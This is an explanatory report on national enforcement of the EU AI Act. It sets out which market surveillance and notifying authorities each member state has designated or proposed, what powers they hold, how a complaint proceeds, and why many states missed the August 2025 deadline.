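# National enforcement of the EU AI Act: which authorities the member states have named, and how ready they are

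## What must each member state set up, and what can its authorities do?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations start in stages between February 2025 and August 2028. Most of its rules concern AI systems and are stricter for more dangerous uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page sets out four levels of risk. Article 5 bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk AI systems may be sold only if they meet detailed requirements. High-risk systems include those for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and those with a safety function in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices (Annex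 I). Chatbots and generators of synthetic images are subject to transparency duties. Most other AI is subject to few duties or none.

The main duties fall on providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, who use it professionally. The 27 member states check that both comply for most AI systems. The European Commission, through its AI Office, checks compliance for general-purpose AI models, meaning models able to do many different tasks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, changed this division of responsibility and postponed several of the Act's dates.

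An EU regulation applies directly, so an employer who runs a banned system breaks the AI Act even if the national parliament has passed no law of its own. But officials can enter an office, copy files or issue a fine only if national law gives them that power. For these powers, the AI Act builds on an older product safety law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). Its Article 14 requires each state to give its authorities a list of powers, and lets the state decide whether an authority uses them alone, works through another public body or first applies to a court. Article 99 of the AI Act also leaves the detailed rules on penalties to national law. Each state therefore needs a designation, which is a binding national act, not just a bill or a government announcement, that gives a named body its powers.

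### The bodies a state must name

Under the core duty in Article 70, every member state must have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, which the Act together calls national competent authorities. One body may do both jobs. The article's current wording appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

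The notifying authority approves and monitors "notified bodies", the outside examiners that must assess some high-risk systems before they are sold. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require such an assessment. The market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale or in use and enforces the rules on them. One market surveillance authority in each state must also serve as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states.

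National competent authorities must act "independently, impartially and without bias". That wording governs how they behave and does not require them to be outside government. In April 2026, for example, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page listed Ireland's enterprise minister as the country's contact point. Article 70 requires each authority to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and technical standards, but the Act sets no minimum headcount or budget. Member states must review these needs every year and report to the Commission on the authorities' staff and funding every two years.

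Member states had to name their authorities and notify the Commission of them by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. The Commission may open an infringement procedure against a state that fails to name its authorities.

The fundamental rights authorities under Article 77 are existing bodies, such as ombudsmen, equality bodies and data protection authorities, that already enforce EU law on fundamental rights. A state only has to identify and list them, and the deadline for this was earlier, 2 November 2024. The AI Act gives them no power to fine a company or take a system off the market, but they may demand documentation that the Act obliges companies to keep. Since the Omnibus, they send these requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. The Omnibus also removed a phrase that had confined these requests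 to Annex III systems. If the documents do not settle whether someone's rights were infringed, a rights body may ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system. Rights bodies keep any powers that other laws give them to approach companies directly, but a body that relies on the AI Act alone now depends on a functioning market surveillance authority.

States are free to choose their market surveillance authorities, except where Article 74 prescribes one:

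- For high-risk AI in Annex I products such as toys or medical devices, the authority that already polices the product takes on the AI rules too.
- For high-risk AI that a bank, insurer or other regulated financial institution uses in direct connection with its financial services, the financial supervisor is responsible.
- For high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes, the state must choose a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions under the EU's data protection directive for police.

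For products and finance, a state may name a different authority from the one the rules specify if it ensures coordination with the sector's own supervisor. The rule for police, migration and justice allows no such exception. It also sets the strictest independence requirement, because the Law Enforcement Directive requires supervisors to be free of outside influence. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

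### What a market surveillance authority can do

The 2019 product regulation gives authorities their basic powers. An authority can demand documents, technical specifications and data, including access to embedded software. Its inspectors can arrive unannounced, enter business premises, buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. It can open an investigation without a complaint. When it finds a breach, it can order the company to fix it. If the company does not, the authority can restrict sales, withdraw the product from the supply chain, recall it from users and impose penalties. If the case is serious and there is no other effective remedy, it can have online content removed or access to a website restricted.

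Under ordinary product law, authorities can inspect those who make, import and sell a product. Article 74 of the AI Act adds deployers, so an authority can examine an employer's use of recruitment software as well as the company that wrote it. The article also lets authorities inspect and take samples remotely, which helps when the software runs on a server elsewhere.

Providers of high-risk systems must give authorities full access to their documentation and to the data sets they used for training, validation and testing. An authority can obtain source code only if it gives reasons, shows that it needs the code to assess conformity, and has either exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's documents and data or found them insufficient.

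Authorities can also overrule a provider who has wrongly classed a system as not high-risk (Article 80), and can demand changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people (Article 82). They can halt real-world trials of AI. When a high-risk system causes a serious incident, the provider must report it within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone dies and 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

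Authorities' rights to access data sets and source code cover only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines those systems, does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. On a literal reading, an authority that investigates a case in 2026 has only the general powers under the product regulation.

Companies have protections too. Before taking a measure, an authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. It must state the exact grounds for the measure and explain how to appeal. It may request only data it strictly needs, and must keep trade secrets confidential.

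### One complaint, step by step

Suppose a call centre buys software from a provider in another member state to score its employees' voices for anger. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The German network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, gives call centres that track their employees' anger as an example on its page *Prohibited practices*. Stefania Marassi's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, published by Wolters Kluwer, explains that the ban binds the employer as well as the provider.

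The authority will need to establish whose voices the software analyses and who sees the scores, because either fact could change the answer. The Commission issued guidelines on the prohibitions on 4 February 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* reports that, under these guidelines, a call centre may track its customers' emotions, and software that infers emotions from written text falls outside the ban because it uses no biometric data. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* describes a further exception for personal training, provided that the human resources department does not see the data.

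Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to a market surveillance authority. An employee could write to the authority in her own country, for example, or her trade union could. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own published or internal procedure. The Act sets no deadline for a reply and gives the complainant no right to a decision. The European Commission nonetheless calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to effective enforcement.

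If the authority has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to evaluate the system for compliance with the whole Act. Because this case involves fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the relevant Article 77 bodies and cooperate with them. Its inspectors can visit the call centre the same week, but they cannot inspect the provider's offices in another member state. If the provider withholds information, the authority can ask its counterpart in that state, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The counterpart may refuse if the request is poorly substantiated or would substantially impair its own work. The case stays with the authority that opened it, because the Act has no rule for transferring it to the provider's home authority. The Act also sets no time limit for the evaluation.

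If the authority finds a breach, it hears the companies, normally allowing them ten working days to respond, and then orders them to correct the breach, withdraw the system or recall it. They have at most 15 working days to comply, or less if other EU product law sets a shorter period. The call centre can comply by switching the software off, but the provider must take corrective action for every affected system it has supplied anywhere in the Union. If the problem crosses borders, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. Any fine requires a separate decision.

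If the provider does nothing, the authority bans or restricts the system on its own market and notifies the Commission and all other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other states must take the system off their markets too.

The provider's home authority may well object to the measure, perhaps because it believes the software only serves training. Under Article 81, the dispute then goes to the Commission, which must decide within 60 days of the original notification if the breach is a prohibited practice, or within six months otherwise. If the Commission upholds the measure, all member states must restrict the system; if not, the first authority must withdraw the measure.

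The hearing and the correction period together take about five weeks. A ban could take effect across the Union roughly nine weeks after the authority announces its intention to act, or about fourteen weeks if another state objects. These are short periods for a cross-border case. The earlier stage, from the employee's letter to the end of the evaluation, is open-ended, and its pace depends on how many competent people the authority employs.

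### Where the AI Office takes over

Some cases bypass this procedure. The Commission has always had sole responsibility for general-purpose AI models under the Act. Since the Omnibus, Article 75 also gives the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems that run on such a model, if the same provider or companies in the same corporate group developed both. One example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models. The AI Office also has exclusive competence over AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. The earlier Article 75 let the AI Office supervise systems built by the model's own provider, but did not call that power exclusive or mention platforms.

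Member states still supervise some AI systems even when the same company made both the model and the system. These are AI in Annex I products, safety components of critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide. The last exception applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) deals only with finance, so it is unclear whether police and border systems are covered. None of these exceptions applies to the rule on large platforms and search engines.

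The AI Office's competence depends on who provides the AI system, and a deployer from outside the provider's corporate group remains under national supervision. The call centre case could therefore be divided between the AI Office and the national authority. The national authority would deal with both the provider and the call centre if the provider had built its emotion software on another company's model. If the provider had used its own general-purpose model, the national authority could still order the call centre to stop, but would have to leave the provider to the AI Office. It could send the AI Office a reasoned request to assess the matter, via the single point of contact, and the AI Office would have up to four months to say whether it would act. A state that has not named a contact point lacks this formal channel.

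The two levels also depend on each other. The AI Office must notify the national authority before taking a system off that country's market, and it can ask national inspectors to investigate on its behalf. If a national authority cannot finish an inquiry into a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can request that information from the AI Office. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

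### When the rules start to apply

The prohibitions began to apply eighteen months before the Act's chapter on market surveillance, which contains the right to complain and the Article 79 procedure. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements, originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. Its recitals cite delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as the main reasons.

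| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duty to have national authorities; rules on penalties; obligations for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; market surveillance procedures and the right to complain |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition, on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generative systems on sale before August 2026 |
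| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the sensitive uses of Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the regulated products of Annex I |

In December 2026, national authorities can act on prohibited practices and transparency, but the high-risk requirements, which will be the largest part of their work, are still a year or more away. Much existing AI will be exempt even then, because a high-risk system on the market before the requirements apply to it comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

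## Which bodies have the member states chosen, and why do they differ?

Each member state must choose a lead body, which normally also becomes the single point of contact, and decide how much power other authorities will have. States that choose the same kind of lead body can still divide power differently. Cyprus and Slovenia both chose their communications regulator to lead, and the Cypriot regulator holds every role. In Slovenia, the regulator shares market surveillance with other authorities, and five bodies act as notifying authorities.

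The Act's default rules make existing supervisors responsible for AI in regulated products and in finance, which pushes every state some way towards sharing enforcement among several authorities. States have more freedom in choosing who supervises other AI, such as recruitment software, AI in schools and chatbots.

The table shows which body leads, or would lead, in each state. It follows a tracker run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, as of 17 June 2026, except that Germany's entry reflects its July law. The bodies in the right-hand column had not been designated as of 17 June.

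| Kind of lead body | Designated | Proposed, announced or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Communications regulator | Cyprus, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Slovenia | Belgium, Czech Republic, Portugal, Romania, Sweden |
| New AI body | Spain | Ireland, Poland |
| Data protection authority | None | Luxembourg; the Netherlands (shared) |
| Consumer protection authority | None | France, Latvia |
| Digital or cybersecurity agency | Denmark, Italy, Malta | Slovakia |
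| Minister | Hungary; Ireland (until its AI Office takes over) | None |

Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had not chosen a lead body. Austria had only an advisory service desk at its broadcasting and telecoms regulator, although a 2023 government plan indicated that the desk would eventually become a market surveillance authority.

### Communications regulators

Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms, post and energy networks, is the largest authority of this kind. The federal government explained this choice in its bill of 9 March 2026, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). It had considered a single authority for all AI systems, possibly under a treaty with the 16 federal states (the Länder), but concluded that this would take too long. It also concluded that leaving everything to the Länder would make consistent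 application harder. The government therefore kept existing supervisors where it could and gave the Bundesnetzagentur the rest. It plans to make the agency responsible for other EU digital laws too, including the Data Act.

The governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, carried the bill in committee on 10 June against the votes of the AfD and the Greens, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The Bundestag passed it the next day, and the law took effect on 29 July. The final text, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), divides market surveillance as follows:

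- Existing product authorities supervise AI in the Annex I products they already check.
- BaFin, the financial supervisor, covers AI directly connected with the regulated activities of the firms it oversees.
- Authorities chosen by each Land cover AI that the Land's own public bodies provide or use, and AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.
- An independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur covers high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration and justice, except where the Länder are responsible.
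- The Bundesnetzagentur covers everything else, including most AI in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure.

The same division applies to prohibited practices. The Bundesnetzagentur handles the case if a private call centre tracks its employees' anger, but if a city council's telephone service does so, the case goes to whichever authority the Land has named. The Bundesrat, which represents the Länder governments, asked the federal government to consider giving the Bundesnetzagentur supervision of all prohibited practices, according to a Bundestag paper. The final law keeps the split, though a Land may delegate its powers to the agency. The industry association Bitkom called the overall design pragmatic, but warned in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* of a patchwork if the Länder do not act together.

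Judging by the government's cost estimate, much of the work lies outside the lead agency. The government expected the law to cost public authorities about €49 million a year, of which about €33 million would fall on the Länder and their municipalities. The bill provided for 43 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur.

The agency runs a coordination centre that provides expertise to other authorities on request and promotes uniform answers to legal questions. The law does not list overruling another authority among the centre's tasks. The agency is also the contact point and the central complaints office. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) describes this arrangement as a "hybrid" approach.

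The smaller states in this group have simpler arrangements. In Cyprus, the Commissioner of Communications is the market surveillance authority, notifying authority and contact point. In Lithuania, the Communications Regulatory Authority is the market surveillance authority and contact point, and the Innovation Agency is the notifying authority. Slovenia's law, in force since November 2025, makes the Agency for Communication Networks and Services the contact point and one of several market surveillance authorities.

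### The data protection authorities' claim

Data protection authorities wanted much of this work for themselves. On 16 July 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted a common position (CNIL, *Data Protection Authorities want to be in charge of high-risk systems*, 2024). According to Pinto's summary in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025), the Board wanted states to make data protection authorities their market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems and their single points of contact. The Board cited their independence, legal and technical skills, and experience with related questions. Its deputy chair, Irene Loizidou Nicolaidou, spoke of their "complete independence and deep understanding" of AI risks (heise online, *EU data protectionists want to take control of the AI regulation*).

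The German government refused data protection authorities the supervisory role even for police, migration and justice, where the Act names them as one of the two options. It argued in the Bundestag bill that dividing supervision between more bodies would blur responsibilities and leave companies with several contacts. It also argued that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation, so they might interpret the Act differently from the Bundesnetzagentur. Finally, it said that AI specialists are scarce and that the authorities would compete for them.

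Germany's state data protection authorities (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder) had already sharply criticised an earlier draft in *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025). Meike Kamp, Berlin's commissioner, called the draft a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". The authorities also argued that the AI Act had already assigned them these tasks. That claim is too strong, because Article 74 leaves member states a choice.

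Their argument about duplication is better. In October 2025 the Datenschutzkonferenz (2025), the joint conference of the federal and state authorities, pointed out that its members would continue to supervise the same police systems under data protection law, with the Bundesnetzagentur added as another supervisor. The government's figures partly support this, since the bill allows the federal data protection commissioner about €1 million a year for extra work created by the law. But giving a data protection authority AI powers would have created a different overlap, with two bodies interpreting the AI Act. The commissioner (BfDI, 2026) answered that clear statutory rules on cooperation can prevent conflicting decisions, and cited the EU Court of Justice's case law on data protection.

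Product experience matters less for police and border systems than for toys or machinery, because data protection authorities know the police and border agencies well and the main danger is to people's rights. The shortage of specialists is a more serious objection, but it applies equally to any design with many authorities, including Germany's.

In its comments on the ministry's draft, Hamburg warned that most other member states involve their data protection authorities more, and that Germany risked infringement proceedings. Pinto's comparison supports the first claim, at least for mid-2025. Of 14 national designs public on 23 July 2025, nine gave the data protection authority a market surveillance role. The Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland gave it none. Some of the 14 designs were only drafts, and Bulgaria's came from a minor party, not the government.

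Luxembourg's bill of December 2024 comes closest to what the Board asked for. It would make the National Commission for Data Protection both the main market surveillance authority and the contact point. The Future of Life Institute still listed it as a draft in June 2026. Under the Dutch draft of April 2026, the Data Protection Authority and the State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) would share the coordinating role, with the RDI as contact point. Ten sector authorities, including these two, would handle both market surveillance and notification. This design uses data protection expertise without requiring one authority to have expertise in every product.

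German data protection authorities may still be given some AI supervision, because the federal law leaves each Land to choose who supervises AI in its own public bodies, which include most German police forces. Companies that use AI will deal with these authorities anyway whenever personal data are involved. *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, on the consultancy blog Dr. Datenschutz, advises that the data protection authorities usually matter more to such companies than the Bundesnetzagentur does.

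### New bodies

Spain created its Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the AI Act became law. AESIA is an autonomous agency of the ministry for digital transformation. According to the Future of Life Institute's June tracker, it is the designated contact point and market surveillance authority, and sector authorities also take part in supervision. Spain's implementing law, which was still a draft in June, would make the Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence the notifying authority.

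Poland plans to create a Commission on Development and Safety of AI, which would be both the market surveillance authority and the contact point. The minister for digitalisation would be the notifying authority. The lower house adopted the bill on 11 June 2026, and on 17 June it was awaiting approval by the upper house.

According to Pinto, a new body can organise itself around the AI Act from the start, but has to recruit staff, settle its procedures and define its role alongside older regulators. An existing body, Pinto adds, has experience and working relations with the companies it supervises, but may have to rearrange its priorities and teams. This helps to explain why the German government, which had little time, chose an existing body, the Bundesnetzagentur. Some experts cited by heise online wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to take on the role first and a separate federal digital authority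 to follow in the medium term.

Ireland's planned National AI Office is new in a more limited sense, because it would coordinate existing authorities and take over as contact point from the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. The government expected to establish it by 2 August 2026. In June the minister was still the contact point.

### Sector regulators, or one door for companies

In Ireland, Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025 designates 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities and four bodies, including two ministers, as notifying authorities. Finland's Law 1377/2025, in force since 1 January 2026, also gives the work to existing authorities, such as the Energy Authority and the Medicines Agency. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, is the contact point and one of four notifying authorities.

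France proposes a similar model with more overlaps. Its competition, consumer affairs and fraud directorate would coordinate the authorities and serve as the contact point. Pinto counted 17 market surveillance authorities in the government's autumn 2025 plan, with two or three often sharing a field. The French data protection authority, CNIL, would supervise 15 areas of AI use. According to Future of Life Institute data from June 2026, France had a bill but had not designated any authorities.

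The case for sector regulators is that they already know their fields. A medicines agency understands clinical risk, and a financial supervisor understands how a bank decides on loans. The Bundesnetzagentur adds that companies keep their existing contacts. This works well for a firm whose AI is used in only one regulated field, such as a maker of medical scanners, but a company that sells the same software to hospitals, banks and city councils could face a different authority for each customer.

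In April 2026 DIHK (2026), the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, called parts of Germany's planned structure opaque. It wanted companies to be able to see quickly which authority is responsible for whom. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, the association of technical inspection companies, welcomed the concentration of work at the Bundesnetzagentur and called for the approval of notified bodies to start quickly.

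To reduce costs for the Länder, the Bundesrat (2026) called for more concentrated enforcement. It urged use of the Act's exception for regulated products and rejected the principle of "one authority, one product" for those products. The Bundestag left the product authorities in charge. In a resolution accompanying the law, it said only that Germany should continue to pursue a "one-stop shop" within its federal system.

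In Germany, a person can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur about any breach of the AI Act. The agency must forward the complaint to the responsible authority and tell the sender which authority that is. The responsible authority then decides the complaint.

### Why the trackers use different labels

The broadest recent comparison comes from ADAPT, an Irish research centre. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), published on 1 September, maps 72 bodies in 30 countries (the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It classes 67% of the countries as "federated", meaning that several existing authorities share enforcement, 26.7% as centralised, and the remaining 6.6% as having no defined structure. Legal texts, decrees or other primary sources support 60 of the 72 entries.

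The percentages correspond to 20, eight and two countries. The eight centralised ones are Austria, Belgium, Estonia, Germany, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and Spain. Several of these labels conflict with other sources. The Dutch draft gives powers to ten authorities, and the Future of Life Institute calls it decentralised. In its tracker, the institute uses Cyprus as its example of a centralised state, but Cyprus is not among the eight. Austria, Belgium and Estonia had not appointed a market surveillance authority by June.

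The labels differ partly because they are based on different criteria. Cabas Arráiz counts a country as centralised if it has created or empowered a "primary entity" to consolidate oversight. Germany fits that description, even though product authorities, BaFin and the Länder keep important powers. The tracker's labels are based on how many authorities hold powers. Neither criterion fully explains the Dutch label, because the mapping names the Data Protection Authority as the central body while the April draft makes the RDI the contact point. The label may reflect an earlier plan. For Cyprus, the sources differ on the facts. Pinto recorded the Cypriot data protection authority as a market surveillance authority in 2025, while the tracker lists only the Commissioner of Communications.

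The totals are also probably too low. The ADAPT database lists 41 market surveillance authorities across all 30 countries, but Ireland has designated 15 and France has proposed 17. That would leave nine for the other 28 countries, so the database can hardly include every sector regulator. Pinto's count includes product authorities that gain AI powers automatically only if a national law or draft names them. Half of the 14 designs in that study had three or fewer market surveillance authorities, and one had 13.

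### Can a minister or a government agency be independent enough?

In Government Decree 344/2025, Hungary appointed its Minister for Enterprise Development as market surveillance authority and contact point, and the National Accreditation Authority as notifying authority. For most AI systems, the Act does not rule out supervision by a minister.

A minister seems unlikely to meet the stricter independence rule that applies to police, migration and justice, because ministers share responsibility for the government's policies, including those on policing and borders. Hungary could solve the problem by giving these fields to another body. The Future of Life Institute lists no other Hungarian market surveillance authority, and it lists the country's data protection authority only as a fundamental rights authority. The high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027, so Hungary still has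 time to change the arrangement.

Italy's choice raises a similar question about independence. Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, names the National Cybersecurity Agency as market surveillance authority and contact point, and the Agency for Digital Italy as notifying authority. A government agency can bring technical skill, but to supervise police and border systems it would also need legal protection from government instructions. The question is easier to answer in Denmark and Malta, where a digital agency leads but the data protection authority is also a market surveillance authority. Denmark has also named its Court Administration.

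Germany tried to build the required independence into the Bundesnetzagentur, an agency that otherwise works under ministerial supervision. The government considered making the whole agency, or one of its departments, independent. It settled on a chamber modelled on the panels that already decide the agency's regulatory cases, as a compromise between the legal requirements and what was practical. The chamber may neither seek nor accept instructions, and staff answer only to its members while working for it. It must report to the Bundestag every year.

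The chamber's weak point is that its members are the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice-presidents. The digital ministry supervises the agency's other AI work, but these officials must ignore the ministry's wishes when they sit as the chamber. The law formally protects their decisions, but a separate authority would not put the same people in both positions.

Another clause gives the finance ministry direct influence, though outside the chamber's work. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority is breaking the AI Act in its handling of taxes, it needs the ministry's agreement to use its enforcement powers. If the two do not agree by the agency's deadline, the ministry takes over the case and supervises an authority in its own area of government. The federal government justified special treatment for tax authorities by citing tax secrecy and the constitutional rules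 on tax administration.

The Bundestag committee added a duty to review the whole structure within 18 months, by late January 2028. The high-risk rules for police, migration and justice will have applied for less than two months by then.

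## Which states are ready, and why did so many miss the deadline?

By December 2026, at least ten of the 27 member states had designated both kinds of authority that Article 70 requires, a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Only two had done so by the 2 August 2025 deadline. Published counts disagree, partly because states have made progress since then and partly because the counts measure different things.

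### The counts since July 2025

Pinto's survey of all 27 states found that on 23 July 2025, ten days before the deadline, 21 governments had not sent an implementing bill to parliament and 13 had not announced which bodies they would use. Only Denmark and Lithuania met the stricter test of having a binding act by 2 August. Finland, Italy, Luxembourg and Romania had bills before parliament, though Romania's bill named no authorities for the AI Act.

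In March 2026 the European Commission's register listed single points of contact for eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). It still listed eight on 15 April: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The Commission marked Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain with an asterisk because their national decisions were still awaiting final adoption, which left five states without that caveat.

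On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute classed nine states as "clear", meaning that they had designated both kinds of authority. Another 12 had "partial clarity", because they had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. The remaining six were "unclear" and had designated no authority.

Four of the nine "clear" states, Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, were missing from the Commission's register in April. The two months between the lists cannot explain why Denmark and Finland were missing, because their laws took effect in August 2025 and January 2026. A state with a law in force can still be absent, because it appears in the register only after its government has notified a contact point and the Commission has considered the notification. The register also seems to lag, since in April it still marked Slovenia's regulator as pending, five months after the Slovenian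 law took effect.

In Latvia, by contrast, the register lists the Consumer Rights Protection Centre without an asterisk, but the institute found only a ministry report recommending the centre for the role. The Latvian government may have told the EU whom to contact before any law gave the centre powers.

In June 2026, Cullen International, which tracks European regulation, found that only four of the 21 states it surveyed had a national AI law in force: Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia. It listed Ireland among ten states with a proposed law, although Ireland had already designated authorities by statutory instrument.

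Germany's law, in force since 29 July, raises the institute's count from nine to ten. Newer surveys do not update that figure. ADAPT's mapping of 1 September sorts countries by the structure of their enforcement. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) mapped national AI laws and bills in October and found that more than half apply the AI Act, but it counts texts rather than states, and some of the bills may never pass.

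The table below therefore follows the institute's June entries, with Germany moved up. Other states may have advanced since. In June, for example, Poland's bill was before the upper house, and a Greek draft was due that month.

| Stage | State | Latest confirmed step |
|---|---|---|
| Designated in law | Cyprus | Designated; among the first to notify the Commission |
| | Denmark | Law in force 2 August 2025, for prohibited practices only |
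| | Finland | Law in force 1 January 2026 |
| | Germany | Law in force 29 July 2026 |
| | Hungary | Government decree of 2025 |
| | Ireland | Statutory instrument of 2025 |
| | Italy | Law in force 10 October 2025 |
| | Lithuania | Designated by the August 2025 deadline |
| | Malta | Designated by June 2026 |
| | Slovenia | Law in force since November 2025 |
| Bill or announcement | Czech Republic | Bill |
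| | France | Bill |
| | Latvia | Ministry report; contact point on the Commission's register |
| | Luxembourg | Bill introduced December 2024 |
| | Netherlands | Draft law published April 2026 |
| | Poland | Bill passed by the lower house on 11 June 2026 |
| | Portugal | Announcement, September 2025 |
| | Romania | Government memorandum, March 2026 |
| | Slovakia | Draft law |
| | Spain | Market surveillance authority designated; notifying authority only in a draft law |
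| | Sweden | Government proposal |
| Nothing formal | Austria | Advisory service desk only |
| | Belgium | Expected lead body named in the coalition agreement |
| | Bulgaria | Ministry coordinating implementation |
| | Croatia | Law in preparation in July 2025 |
| | Estonia | Law in preparation in July 2025 |
| | Greece | Draft law expected in June 2026 |

### Denmark: on time, but for part of the Act

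Denmark met the deadline by legislating in two steps. Digitalisation minister Stage Olsen presented the first bill in February 2025 as a framework for supervising prohibited AI (*Skriftlig fremsættelse*, 2025). The bill became Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), which took effect on 2 August 2025.

Under this law, the Agency for Digital Government is the notifying authority and contact point, and it supervises the bans on five practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The Data Protection Authority supervises two more bans, on predicting crime from people's profiles and on sorting people by their biometric data. The Court Administration supervises the courts' use of AI outside their judicial work. Inspectors may enter business premises without a court order and examine an AI system on the spot. The authorities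 can order companies to comply with the seven bans, and can temporarily prohibit a system that may pose a risk while they investigate it.

The agency used these powers to complete its first checks on prohibited practices in September 2026, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026).

The second step was a bill for the whole Act. The same minister told a parliamentary committee in September 2025 that it would replace the first law and add rules on high-risk systems and transparency (Stage, 2025, *Orientering om høring over udkast til lovforslag*). The draft was meant to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to Danske Regioner (2025), the association of Denmark's regions. The transparency duties began to apply the same day. The legislative programme sent to Folketinget, the Danish parliament, scheduled the bill for late February 2026.

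The Danish government introduced the bill, but it lapsed when the country held an election in March. In early August the ministry said work to name supervisors for the transparency rules was still under way, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year.

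There is no clear sign that the bill had returned by early December. A different AI bill, easily confused with this one, went out for consultation on 14 September. That bill, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), concerns public bodies that process personal data when they develop or use AI.

The gap has probably grown since the summer. Denmark's first law lists the prohibitions by letter, from (a) to (g), so the version in force in July 2026 gives no authority the power to order compliance with the newest one. That prohibition, on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December. The tracker rates Denmark "clear" because it has both kinds of authority, but it does not measure how much of the Act those authorities can enforce.

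### Why governments were late

Pinto attributes the delays to disputes over who should get which powers, slow legislatures and elections. France is an example of such a dispute, as its government reportedly spent months dividing the work between authorities. Luxembourg's government chose its authorities early and introduced a bill in December 2024, but the bill was still a draft eighteen months later.

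The strongest evidence that elections caused delays comes from Denmark, where a finished bill lapsed. Germany's early election in 2025 also slowed the work, but it explains only part of the delay, since the cabinet did not adopt its bill until 10 February 2026, about a year after the vote. The government also had to agree with the Länder on how to divide the work and decide how to make part of the Bundesnetzagentur independent.

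By June 2026 all 27 states had identified their fundamental rights authorities under the same Act, which supports the view that legislation was the main obstacle. This task was simpler because governments only had to list existing bodies, without dividing up new powers or passing a law to grant them. The lists ranged from one authority each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. Some were still late, and Italy's was missing nine months after its deadline.

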